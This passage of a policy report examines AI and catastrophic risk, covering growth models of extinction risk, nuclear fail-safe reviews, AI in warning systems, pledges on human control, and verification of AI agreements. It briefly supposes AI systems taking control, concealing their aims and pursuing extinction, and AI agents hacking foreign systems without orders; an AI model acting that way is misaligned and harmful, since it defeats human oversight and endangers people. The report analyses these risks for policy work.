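In every scenario, AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help and to conceal what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps unintentionally, but opposes shutting down AI development because people value its benefits. The team did not estimate a probability.

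Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that the greater danger is losing control of AI. An AI that had taken control would not need one overwhelming attack, because it could take as long as it liked. This is a fair criticism of judging extinction risk by the power of individual weapons. But the argument assumes that the AI has taken control, and how likely that is remains the hardest part of the question.

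Survival can also be a low standard of safety. Sienicki and Sienicki list two other outcomes people could survive: a collapse from which civilization never recovers, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. A nuclear war that killed 2 billion people might not be an existential catastrophe if civilization recovered. The policy that minimizes risk in a model that counts only existential catastrophes may therefore be a poor guide to preventing such a war.

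### Growth as a way out of danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that speeding up technology across the board usually makes humanity more likely to survive. Their simplest model has only state risk, which depends on the level of technology. Total risk is

X = ∫ δ(A) / s(A) dA

where δ(A) is the annual risk at technology level A and s(A) is the speed at which the world passes through that level. The chance of surviving forever is exp(−X). If the world passes through a dangerous level twice as fast, that level contributes half as much risk. If the risk never falls toward zero, catastrophe is certain in the long run and a temporary acceleration makes no difference. Otherwise, acceleration helps. Stagnation at any level with some risk makes catastrophe inevitable.

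Their second model explains why risk might fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive is worth more, so they sacrifice more consumption for safety. Annual risk first rises with technology and then declines, a pattern known as a Kuznets curve. The model assumes that governments make this trade-off optimally. If the value of extra consumption doesn't decline quickly enough as people get richer, catastrophe is eventually certain even under the best policy.

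In one simulation, the risk to humanity's survival is now 0.1% a year and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. A one-time risk of about 1.1% from the jump would cancel the benefit.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider transition risk, letting annual risk rise with the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, each invention is equally dangerous at any speed, so the pace doesn't change total transition risk. If ζ is above 1, faster progress makes each invention more dangerous. In the ten-invention example, acceleration doubles the risk per invention if ζ is about 1.3, and leaves overall risk unchanged if ζ is about 1.4. Good policy can make acceleration safer, especially if one precaution covers many experiments at once, as monitoring wastewater for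 new diseases does, unlike safety equipment that every laboratory must buy.

In a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, takes the paper to mean that danger is a reason to speed up, and that caution should guide the direction of progress rather than slow it. But according to a passage it quotes, the safest growth rate can be finite, so progress can also be too fast.

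### When the growth argument fails

The assumption of optimal policy is hard to meet when states are rivals. In a forum discussion titled *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter called Carl points out that fear of conquest can drive countries to spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they become. Wealth might make each government care more about safety without ending the arms race between them.

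Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which acceleration is fatal. Protective policies and tools improve on a fixed schedule, however fast other technology advances, and cut the annual risk in proportion to the square of time. Humanity may survive if the danger from technology grows less than in proportion to time, but catastrophe is certain if it grows faster than that. They present this as an extreme case, but it resembles the future that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, in which research accelerates while people and institutions do not. The growth argument is therefore weakest for the kind of progress that AI is most likely to bring.

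Another objection, from a comment on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, is that the argument may break down if risk is still low but a very high peak lies ahead, as it might with advanced AI. Spending a larger share of resources on safety could lower the peak without changing growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner might not disagree. They say their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since one of the main benefits of growth in their model is that it brings strict regulation sooner.

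### How much danger is growth worth?

Even if AI raises the risk of extinction, some people might accept that in return for a much richer world. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) calculates how much risk would be worth taking. In its model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. Under these assumptions, society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth more than 10 years of consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about 6 years of consumption, and this value rises as people get richer.

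How quickly it rises depends on γ, a number that measures how fast extra consumption loses its value.

| γ | Years of AI use | Growth in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If γ is 1, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, even infinite consumption would justify at most a one-in-seven chance, because there is a limit to how much consumption can improve life. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the growth rate is only five times the risk, so society should stop at once for either value of γ.

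Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up", so the table is more useful for showing how sensitive the answer is than for deciding what to do. Even at higher values of γ, which otherwise favor caution, people might reasonably accept more risk if AI also led to medicines that greatly extended life, since they would be trading one chance of death against another. The model also implies that poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich ones, because extra consumption is worth more to them, but it can't be used to determine whose preference should count when everyone shares the risk.

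In Jones's basic model, stopping is perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticize this assumption in this kind of work. If AI could end some existing danger, stopping would be less attractive than the table suggests.

### Changing the order of inventions

Governments and researchers can also try to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, which is called differential technological development. Bostrom points out that this could help even if people will eventually invent every possible technology, because a protection does more good if it arrives before the danger.

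Suppose each of ten dangerous inventions has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one protective technology would halve that chance for every invention after it. For the same ten inventions, the total risk is 9.6% if the protection comes last, 7.3% if it comes after the fifth, and 4.9% if it comes first.

Bostrom advises against working on laser separation of uranium, which could make bomb material easier to produce, and favors tools that detect disease outbreaks or secret weapons programs. Trammell and Aschenbrenner support growth, but they agree that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding or slowing all research.

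Few technologies are purely protective. Bostrom gives the example of hardened missile silos, which protect a country's ability to retaliate, but enough silos to guarantee retaliation could also hold enough missiles to threaten a first strike. Sensors that uncover a secret weapons program might also find the submarines a rival relies on for deterrence. AI tools for designing vaccines can also help someone design a pathogen, and software that finds security flaws helps attackers or defenders, depending on who uses it first.

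Inventions also lead to one another, so funding a protective technology may bring a dangerous one closer. Some dangers may have no affordable defense. Bostrom thinks nuclear weapons may be one of them, in which case changing the order of inventions could only delay the danger.

A technology can be worth speeding up even if it also helps attackers. If a tool made attacks 10% more common but cut the share that succeeded by 30%, successful attacks would still fall by 23%. Researchers can often improve that balance through how they release a tool, for instance by giving it to defenders first. Some protections, such as masks and better ventilation, are almost useless to an attacker.

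## Technical safeguards against nuclear war

A nuclear-armed state can make war less likely by changing its own equipment, procedures and deployments, often without a rival's consent. Some changes prevent false alarms, while others give leaders more time to check an alarm or a way to ask the other side about it. These changes do much less to stop a leader who has decided to attack.

### Fail-safe reviews

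A fail-safe review is an independent search of a country's nuclear weapons, warning systems and command network for faults that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. It is meant to find these faults before they cause an alarm. For example, a Russian review before the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995 might have found that launch notices could fail to reach radar crews, a problem that would have cost very little to fix.

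The reviewers in an American review that reported in 1992 shared the optimism of the time and thought the threat of a massive surprise attack had virtually disappeared, according to a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Congress required a new review in the defense authorization act for 2022. The reviewers finished in 2024, and Congress received a briefing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* describes these steps but gives no findings, so it does not show whether the review uncovered serious faults or whether the Pentagon corrected them. Some secrecy makes sense, because a list of weaknesses would help an attacker. But the government could safely publish the questions the reviewers asked, so that other nuclear states could use them.

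In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for new "AI-informed" fail-safe reviews of nuclear weapons systems. It argues that AI may undermine three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment is central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. AI is also used in intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, so a review of the command network alone would miss much of its use.

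The argument about scope is stronger, because older equipment also did not always behave as designed. A useful first step would be to list every place where AI output can reach a nuclear decision, then check which of them share components. In the earlier illustration, using one AI model to read both satellite and radar data made joint false alarms about 200 times more common. Finding the shared model in such a review could make it possible to reverse that increase.

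A government can carry out a review without negotiating with anyone. The European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) argues that nuclear states should conduct such reviews regularly. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* lists workshops with partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and the United Kingdom. Russia is not on that list, although it and the United States have nearly all the warheads on high alert.

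### Testing and limits for AI in warning systems

Tests of warning software are meant to catch errors before they reach a leader. The Federation of American Scientists recommends tests designed for each nuclear application, covering false alarms, deliberate deception by an enemy, and performance that worsens as conditions change. To show with 95% confidence that a program misjudges fewer than 1 in 1,000 alarms, testers would need about 3,000 cases without an error. Collecting that many real alarms would take 30 years at 100 a year, so testers would have to rely mostly on simulated ones.

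The recommended tests also cover the people who use the software. To measure automation bias, testers could insert false alarms into exercises and count how many the officers report to their superiors. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) points out that testing practices for commercial AI are already partly public. Governments could therefore discuss these practices without revealing secret programs, though nuclear systems would need a stricter standard.

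A tool that an agency introduces for maintenance or sorting images can gradually acquire a role in decisions. The Federation of American Scientists suggests requiring a new review, new tests and new authorization before a tool takes on such a role.

One limit on AI in warning systems might be to keep sensor readings separate from intelligence. Austin Long of MIT, in a paper for the federation's 2026 roundtable, suggests that AI could speed up warning by combining sensor data with intelligence on an adversary's readiness and patrols. Long expects the added risk of false alarms to be modest compared with that of the existing semi-automated system. But in a crisis, software that combined the two could issue a confident warning based on one faulty sensor reading, and officers might not notice that only one sensor had detected anything.

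### Submarine distance and alert levels

Barrett and colleagues used their false-alarm model to test two changes in how the United States and Russia deploy their forces. The table gives the median annual probability of inadvertent war between the two countries. "Calm launches possible" means leaders might launch on a false alarm even outside a crisis.

| Change | Assumption | Neither country | One country | Both countries |
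|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines farther from the rival's coast | Calm launches possible | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Submarines farther from the rival's coast | No calm launches | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Lower alert half the time | Calm launches possible | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Lower alert half the time | No calm launches | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Moving submarines away from a rival's coast gives the rival's leaders more time to find out that an alarm is false, because the submarines' missiles would take about as long to arrive as land-based ones. The submarines could still retaliate, because their missiles have intercontinental range. The country that moves its submarines also benefits, because its own cities are the likely target if the rival launches by mistake.

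The rival has to believe that the submarines have moved, but proving where they are could expose them to attack. Sensors near a country's own coast might partly solve this, since they could show that nearby waters were clear of submarines without tracking them in the open ocean. AI could improve those sensors, but a navy might then use the same software to hunt submarines elsewhere. Barrett and colleagues add that a state could exploit its rival's trust by bringing its submarines back for a surprise attack.

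Lowering the alert level of nuclear forces prevents a leader who believes a false alarm from launching at once. The idea comes from the nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig, who suggested taking forces off alert in secret so that an attacker would never know when to strike. If both countries do this half the time, the modelled risk falls by about half. This result follows almost directly from the assumption that false alarms never lead to a launch while forces are at lower alert.

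The figures also assume that governments would stay at lower alert half the time during a crisis, when they would be least willing to do so. A more realistic policy, which might also work better, is for both countries to lower their alert nearly all the time in calm periods and never in a crisis. The median would then be about 0.3%, the same as if leaders would launch only in a crisis. But returning to full alert at the start of a crisis could look like preparation for an attack.

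AI could also undermine the secrecy that Podvig's plan depends on. Software that combined satellite images with radio traffic might be able to detect when missile crews had stood down. If only one country had this ability, it would know the best moment to strike. Barrett and colleagues recommend that governments continually test whether outsiders can tell what their alert level is.

### Crisis communications

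A secure line between leaders could prevent an incident from growing into a war. In the 2024 expert survey, Williams and colleagues propose a network, modeled on the planned CATALINK, that would connect the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. Existing hotlines mostly link pairs of countries, and governments have sometimes cut them off or left calls unanswered. The proposed network would be encrypted, keep working if ordinary infrastructure failed, and let several leaders talk at once.

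A call might do little to resolve a warning of a massive attack, because a leader who had launched one would probably deny it. If an innocent leader always denies it and a guilty one does so nine times in ten, a denial reduces the odds that the attack is real by only a tenth. Calls are more useful when a leader has something to admit, such as an accidental launch or an AI agent that broke into foreign computers without orders. They also help more over several days than in the last ten minutes. Many survey participants cited the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that communication is valuable, while skeptics feared that leaders would ignore the network or use it to mislead each other. AI-generated voices make it more important for the network to verify who is speaking.

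### What experts expect the measures to achieve

Williams and colleagues asked participants how much each of six measures would reduce the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, and how likely governments were to adopt it. In the table, the product is the median reduction multiplied by the median chance of adoption.

| Measure | Experts: reduction | Experts: adoption | Experts: product | Superforecasters: reduction | Superforecasters: adoption | Superforecasters: product |
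|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 15% | 3.8% | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Fail-safe reviews | 20% | 15% | 3% | 10% | 7% | 0.7% |
| AI risk assessment | 20% | 20% | 4% | 7% | 9% | 0.6% |
| Ratified nuclear test ban | 10% | 6.5% | 0.7% | 5% | 5% | 0.3% |
| End to production of bomb material | 9% | 5% | 0.5% | 3% | 5% | 0.2% |
| No sole launch authority for the US president | 10% | 10% | 1% | 3% | 4% | 0.1% |
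| All six together | 50% | not asked | – | 42% | not asked | – |

Under "AI risk assessment", the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would agree on how to judge the risks of AI in their nuclear command systems, then stop using the applications they judged too dangerous. They could keep using AI for other purposes.

For this measure, multiplying the experts' median expected reduction in risk by their median chance of adoption gives a 4% reduction (20% × 20%), which would lower their median forecast from 5% to 4.8%. Multiplying medians is only a rough guide because the experts who expect a measure to work best may not be the ones who think its adoption likely. Suppose three experts expect reductions of 50%, 20% and 5%, and put the chance of adoption at 2%, 20% and 60% respectively. Multiplying the medians gives 4%, but the experts' own products are 1%, 4% and 3%, with a median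 of 3%. The survey has a similar mismatch for a crisis network, since a 25% cut in a 5% risk is 1.25 percentage points, but the median expert expected the network to remove only 0.85 points.

The products also count partial adoption as failure. If only the United States and Russia reviewed their systems, the world would probably be safer, but this would not meet the survey's condition that all nuclear states take part.

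The experts' median answers also suggest that the measures overlap, while the superforecasters' do not. If each measure worked independently, the experts' answers on the six measures would imply a combined reduction of 65%, more than the 50% they expected. The superforecasters' answers would imply 36%, less than the 42% they expected.

Much of the disagreement about fail-safe reviews stems from different views of how nuclear wars are likely to start. Reviews that halved the risk from accidents and false alarms would reduce the total risk by 20% only if those causes accounted for 40% of it. Skeptics in the survey thought those causes contributed little. Experts with more years in the field also tended to expect less from the measures in general.

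Eight percent of the experts thought that requiring other officials to approve a president's launch order would increase the risk of nuclear war, because it could slow a response and weaken deterrence.

Experts thought giving a nonprofit $500 million to promote fail-safe reviews would double the chance of adoption to 30%. Superforecasters expected the chance to rise only from 7% to 10%.

### AI as a safeguard

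AI can help monitor treaties by searching satellite images for missile sites and launchers. The Federation of American Scientists considers image sorting and some kinds of verification support to be among the less risky uses of AI. The same ability could help plan a first strike, but an attacker would need to know where every launcher is at the time of the attack, whereas treaty monitoring requires only a good count.

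If a treaty allows 100 mobile launchers and a country secretly has 150, software that finds 90% of them would count about 135, enough to expose the violation. If each detection is independent, the chance of finding all 150 at once is about one in 7 million. Raising the detection rate to 99.9% would hardly improve the monitoring but would raise the chance of finding them all to 86%. Monitors can also use week-old pictures, which are little use for targeting a launcher that moves.

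Monitoring software does not need the speed or near-perfect coverage that a first strike would, but a rival cannot easily tell how a government is using its software. Long notes that machine learning already helps process the satellite images on which much American nuclear and conventional targeting depends. He wrote that this had not produced risky results and might prevent mistakes like the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The strike on the school in Minab came less than three weeks after the roundtable, though it is still unclear whether AI contributed to it.

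Software that helps officers recognize false alarms could also help an attacker, though less obviously. A program that tracks objects well enough to rule out a missile could also guide interceptors toward missiles fired in retaliation. Software that only reports broken sensors would be much less useful for a first strike, so it is one of the better candidates for early use.

AI could also help train leaders by simulating realistic crises that include false alarms. A president who had been fooled several times in exercises might learn to ask which sensors had detected an attack and whether anyone had checked them. But an AI opponent that escalates as readily as the models in Payne's games could teach leaders to expect escalation, so trainers would need to include opponents that back down. Military planners could use the same simulator to practice a disarming strike hundreds of times. This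 practice might persuade a leader that the real sensors and weapons would work together, even though it would not prove it.

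## International agreements and when rivals can make them

No treaty limits how a nuclear-armed state may use AI in its nuclear forces. Governments have instead made pledges, most of them about the decision to launch. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the wording of these pledges. The table lists the main texts and newer ones about AI in general or its other military uses.

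| Date | Parties | What the text covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Political pledge |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political pledge |
| December 2024 | US Congress | AI should not compromise the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decision | US law, as a statement of policy |
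| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Human control and oversight of nuclear command systems | Not binding |
| February 2026 | India | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" | National statement |
| Spring 2026 | Russia | Human judgment plays "a decisive role" in nuclear matters | National statement |
| November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies (Paris Call) | Outside testing of AI "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Voluntary |
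| November 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi | Human involvement in major military decisions that use AI | Verbal understanding |
| Proposed for 2027 | G20 members (Manchester Compact) | Human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks | Proposal only |

France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Britain will seek the Manchester Compact during its G20 presidency, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact is so far only a plan, but it could reach the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, because both are in the G20.

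### What the pledges leave out

Small differences in wording change what a pledge covers. The American, British and French pledge of 2022 includes actions "critical to informing" a decision, so it arguably applies to software that filters which alarms reach the president. The Biden-Xi statement applies only to the decision itself. The principle Congress endorsed in section 1638 of the defense authorization act for 2025 concerns carrying out a decision the president has already made. In May 2026 the Trump administration returned to the broader version and promised a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions.

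Even the broader version doesn't define its terms. The Pentagon has used "in the loop" since 2012 for systems in which a person must select and authorize each target. A person who can only step in to stop the machine is "on the loop". Russia calls human control an important constraint but opposes putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into agreements, because international law doesn't define it. Pakistan supports the phrase. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) argues that such gaps are holding back governance. A government could give an official 30 seconds to approve a launch that software had recommended and still claim to have kept most of these pledges.

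None of the nuclear texts sets a minimum time for a human decision. They also don't stop a state from using AI to track a rival's submarines or break into its command network. Nor do they cover the growing use of AI in intelligence analysis. In March 2026 the commander of American nuclear forces called AI and machine learning "now integral" to the command's mission of interpreting large streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

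Israel and North Korea have not pledged to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Israel does not acknowledge having any, so it could hardly make that promise.

### The vote at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) goes further than most of the national pledges. It demands human control over whole nuclear command systems, not only over launch, and urges nuclear powers to publish policies that put this into practice. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, as Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*.

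The United States voted against the General Assembly resolution on nuclear command even though its own policy requires a human in the loop. Its objection seems to have been more about who makes the rules. When it opposed a companion resolution on military AI, its delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. That resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with Russia, Israel and North Korea also against. The vote on nuclear command is therefore poor evidence that the nuclear powers want to automate launch, and better evidence that they do not want the General Assembly to supervise them.

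The Assembly also put nuclear command on its agenda for 2026, which gives states a regular occasion to discuss it. In separate UN talks on autonomous weapons that ended in November, states committed to developing regulations by 2028, though Russian opposition weakened the text, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### American and Chinese talks in 2026

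After a summit in May, China announced a dialogue on AI with the United States, but the US government had issued no similar statement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September, and this time both governments announced results. The two leaders agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said the new dialogue would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

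Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the Biden-Xi statement because it covers conventional operations, but weaker because a human can be involved without being in control, and the two sides could disagree about what counts as "major". Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

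The incident channel may be more useful, because either government could use it to admit quickly that its country's AI agents had broken into a system without orders. Neither side would need to inspect anything.

Broader rules look unlikely for now. In September Trump told the United Nations that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). The two expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

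### How beliefs about the race change the game

Rivals in AI face either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma (also called an assurance game), depending on what their leaders think a race would bring. Trust would be enough to keep both sides to an agreement only in a trust dilemma.

Suppose that two states choose between racing and holding back. Mutual restraint is worth 4 to each, and a race between them is worth 1 to each. A state that holds back while its rival races gets 0. A state that races alone gets 10 if this brings a decisive advantage, but only 1 if the rival soon catches up. If its leaders put the chance of a decisive advantage at q, they value racing alone at

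10q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 9q

This is more than the 4 from mutual restraint if q is above one-third. The last column of the table shows how likely the rival must be to hold back for restraint to be the better choice.

| Believed chance of a decisive advantage | Value of racing alone | Game | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | Assurance | 32% |
| 20% | 2.8 | Assurance | 45% |
| 30% | 3.7 | Assurance | 77% |
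| 50% | 5.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |

One government's belief can prevent an agreement. If American leaders put the chance at 50% and Chinese leaders at 10%, the Americans race whatever China does. Chinese leaders expect this and race too, because a payoff of 1 is better than 0. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is close to the belief that produces a prisoner's dilemma. If China has not yet joined the race, a change of mind among American leaders might still make a difference.

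Two governments can face different incentives on different issues. Letting software launch nuclear weapons would bring the United States or China little advantage and some danger to itself, so an assurance game describes that choice better than a prisoner's dilemma does. Bessent made a similar distinction when he said that American labs must keep their lead but that the understanding on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition".

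### How likely must detection be?

An agreement can survive a temptation to cheat if cheaters expect to be caught often enough. Suppose that a state gains 10 from cheating undetected and loses 40 if others catch it. With a chance p of detection, cheating is worth

10 × (1 − p) − 40p

which is negative if p is above 20%. In general, the chance of detection must exceed the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

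Detection doesn't have to be this likely every year. If cheating takes five years and inspectors have a 5% chance of discovering it in each, the total chance is about 23%, which is just enough to deter it. But inspection has to be much better when a state has more to gain. A state that expected to gain 360 from secretly building superintelligence would cheat unless the total chance of detection was above 90%.

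Deterring cheating depends as much on the size of the penalty as on the chance of detection. If other countries were willing to impose a penalty of only 10, the chance of detection would have to be above 50%. A country that gained a decisive advantage before it was caught might face no penalty at all.

### Why inspection can defeat an agreement

More inspection doesn't always help, because inspectors can learn too much. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is the main reason rivals seldom limit their weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying without revealing so much that it endangers the state, and often no level of monitoring does both.

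For example, suppose that a limit on mobile missile launchers would give each side 5 units of benefit, and that inspectors need a 20% chance of detecting a violation. If visits to a few factories gave them that chance, and the secrets they exposed did the host only 2 units of harm, both sides would gain by signing. But if the inspectors had to search every garage, they would learn where to aim in a first strike. If that did 8 units of harm, the host would refuse to sign, even if it did not intend to cheat.

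One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq in the 1990s, where UN inspectors worked to verify that the country had given up its banned weapons. The United States reportedly used information from the inspections to help choose targets for air strikes in 1998. A state can therefore refuse inspectors because it fears attack as well as because it is hiding banned weapons.

Limits on software are hard to verify, and inspections are risky. Rendall and colleagues note that AI can't be counted as easily as planes or missiles. Operators could replace a warning program the day after an inspector approved it. Reading the code would also show a rival how to fool the program or break into it, and AI that finds software flaws makes that exposure more dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) accepts that international limits on AI would be difficult to verify and recommends that states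 limit themselves.

A physical barrier might be easier to verify than a program. The Arms Control Association proposes technical talks on "firebreaks", automated blocks in command systems that would stop AI from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. If the barrier were a switch that only a person could close, an inspector might be able to examine it without reading any code. But the switch would be inside one of the most secret places in the country, and the inspector would have no way of knowing whether another route bypassed it.

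### Counting chips

Advanced AI also depends on physical things that are easier to monitor. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialized chips, which come from a small number of factories and use a lot of electricity. An agreement to limit the AI race could start by counting these chips. But the same chip can run a weather model or a project the agreement forbids, so inspectors would also need to know what each chip was being used for.

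Aarne and Petrie's proposed built-in processors, known as hardware-enabled guarantees, are meant to answer that question and could also enforce rules about how a chip is used. A rival might learn that a data center had stayed below an agreed limit without seeing its models or data. This would ease the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because a country could prove more about its compliance while exposing fewer secrets.

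Existing commercial processor designs are probably not secure enough for rivals to trust, and one side might have hidden a backdoor in them. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rivals design the processor jointly, with each country justifying every choice. Rivals that could not work together might instead each supply their own processor for every chip, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. Using two processors might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10%.

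They also propose testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If a state slipped n compromised chips into production, the chance of testing at least one would be

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of testing at least one compromised chip is 63% if there are 1,000 of them and over 99% if there are 5,000. Assuming the test always recognizes a compromised chip, the chance of detection reaches the 20% threshold from the earlier example at about 223 chips. Sampling alone could therefore deter a state from cheating on a large scale, but it would do almost nothing against small-scale cheating, because the chance of testing any particular chip is only 0.1%. Aarne and Petrie warn that a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model from the system, so they want several other layers of detection.

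A state could also avoid the system by building chips in an undeclared factory or stockpiling older chips that have no such processor. Aarne and Petrie propose registering factories and data centers, and they expect intelligence agencies to look for hidden ones, as they already do for nuclear weapons programs. They also warn that a flaw in the mechanism that licenses chips to operate might let one bloc restrict the other's chips. A government would hesitate to let a rival help design a mechanism that could shut down its data centers in a crisis.

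Even a perfect version of the system would be better suited to limiting a race for superintelligence than to keeping AI out of nuclear command. A program that sorts radar alarms might run on a few ordinary computers, and Aarne and Petrie accept that the system would probably not cover small amounts of computing power.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. An international body would have controlled the raw materials for nuclear weapons and had a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were in place, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first.

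The plan failed partly because inspection would have opened Soviet territory to a rival that had the bomb, as Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict. But better inspection would not have solved the whole problem, because the Americans would still have known how to build a bomb and the Soviets would not. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Other researchers also blame the emerging Cold War, secrecy and American domestic politics.

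The United States does not let China buy Nvidia's best AI chips. A treaty that froze each country's computing power at today's level could fail because it would preserve the American lead. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability in AI would mean.

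### Missiles with inspectors, germs without

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how a narrow inspection can succeed. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, nearly 2,700 in total. Because the ban was complete, a single missile would prove a violation, and nobody had to count the ones that remained. American inspectors outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk could X-ray certain missile canisters as they left, to check for a banned missile that resembled a permitted one. The inspectors learned little about where the Soviet Union kept its other weapons.

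In terms of the earlier formula, the treaty collapsed more because the loss from being caught was too small than because the chance of being caught was too low. Inspections ended on schedule in 2001, but American intelligence still discovered that Russia was testing a forbidden cruise missile. The United States publicly accused Russia of this in 2014. Russia denied it and went on to deploy the missile, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

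The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but has no system for verifying compliance. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its program. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, but President Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

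States later tried to add inspections to the convention. The United States rejected the draft rules in 2001, arguing that inspectors would be unlikely to catch cheaters but could expose the secrets of drug companies and defensive research. This argument closely matches Coe and Vaynman's explanation. Biology and AI pose a similar problem because the same laboratory or program can serve peaceful and military purposes, and it is hard to tell which from the outside.

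The Biological Weapons Convention gives governments a legal basis for condemning and punishing biological weapons programs, but it has worked best for states that did not want the weapons anyway. The United States, for example, had already ended its own offensive program in 1969, before the treaty existed.

### Are unverifiable pledges worth making?

In November 2026 Perry World House argued that AI in nuclear systems may offer more room for agreement than other areas of AI or nuclear arms control. Concern about AI has created diplomatic momentum that the older treaties have lost. It also argued that critics exaggerate the problem of fast-moving technology, because armed forces adopt AI much more slowly than companies develop it. The systems covered by an agreement made now would therefore take years, rather than months, to stabilize.

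Slow adoption is a good reason to negotiate early, but it offers less protection once a military command is using a program, because an update can quickly change what the program does. Perry World House acknowledges that governments also like to keep their options open while a technology is new, which is another obstacle to agreement.

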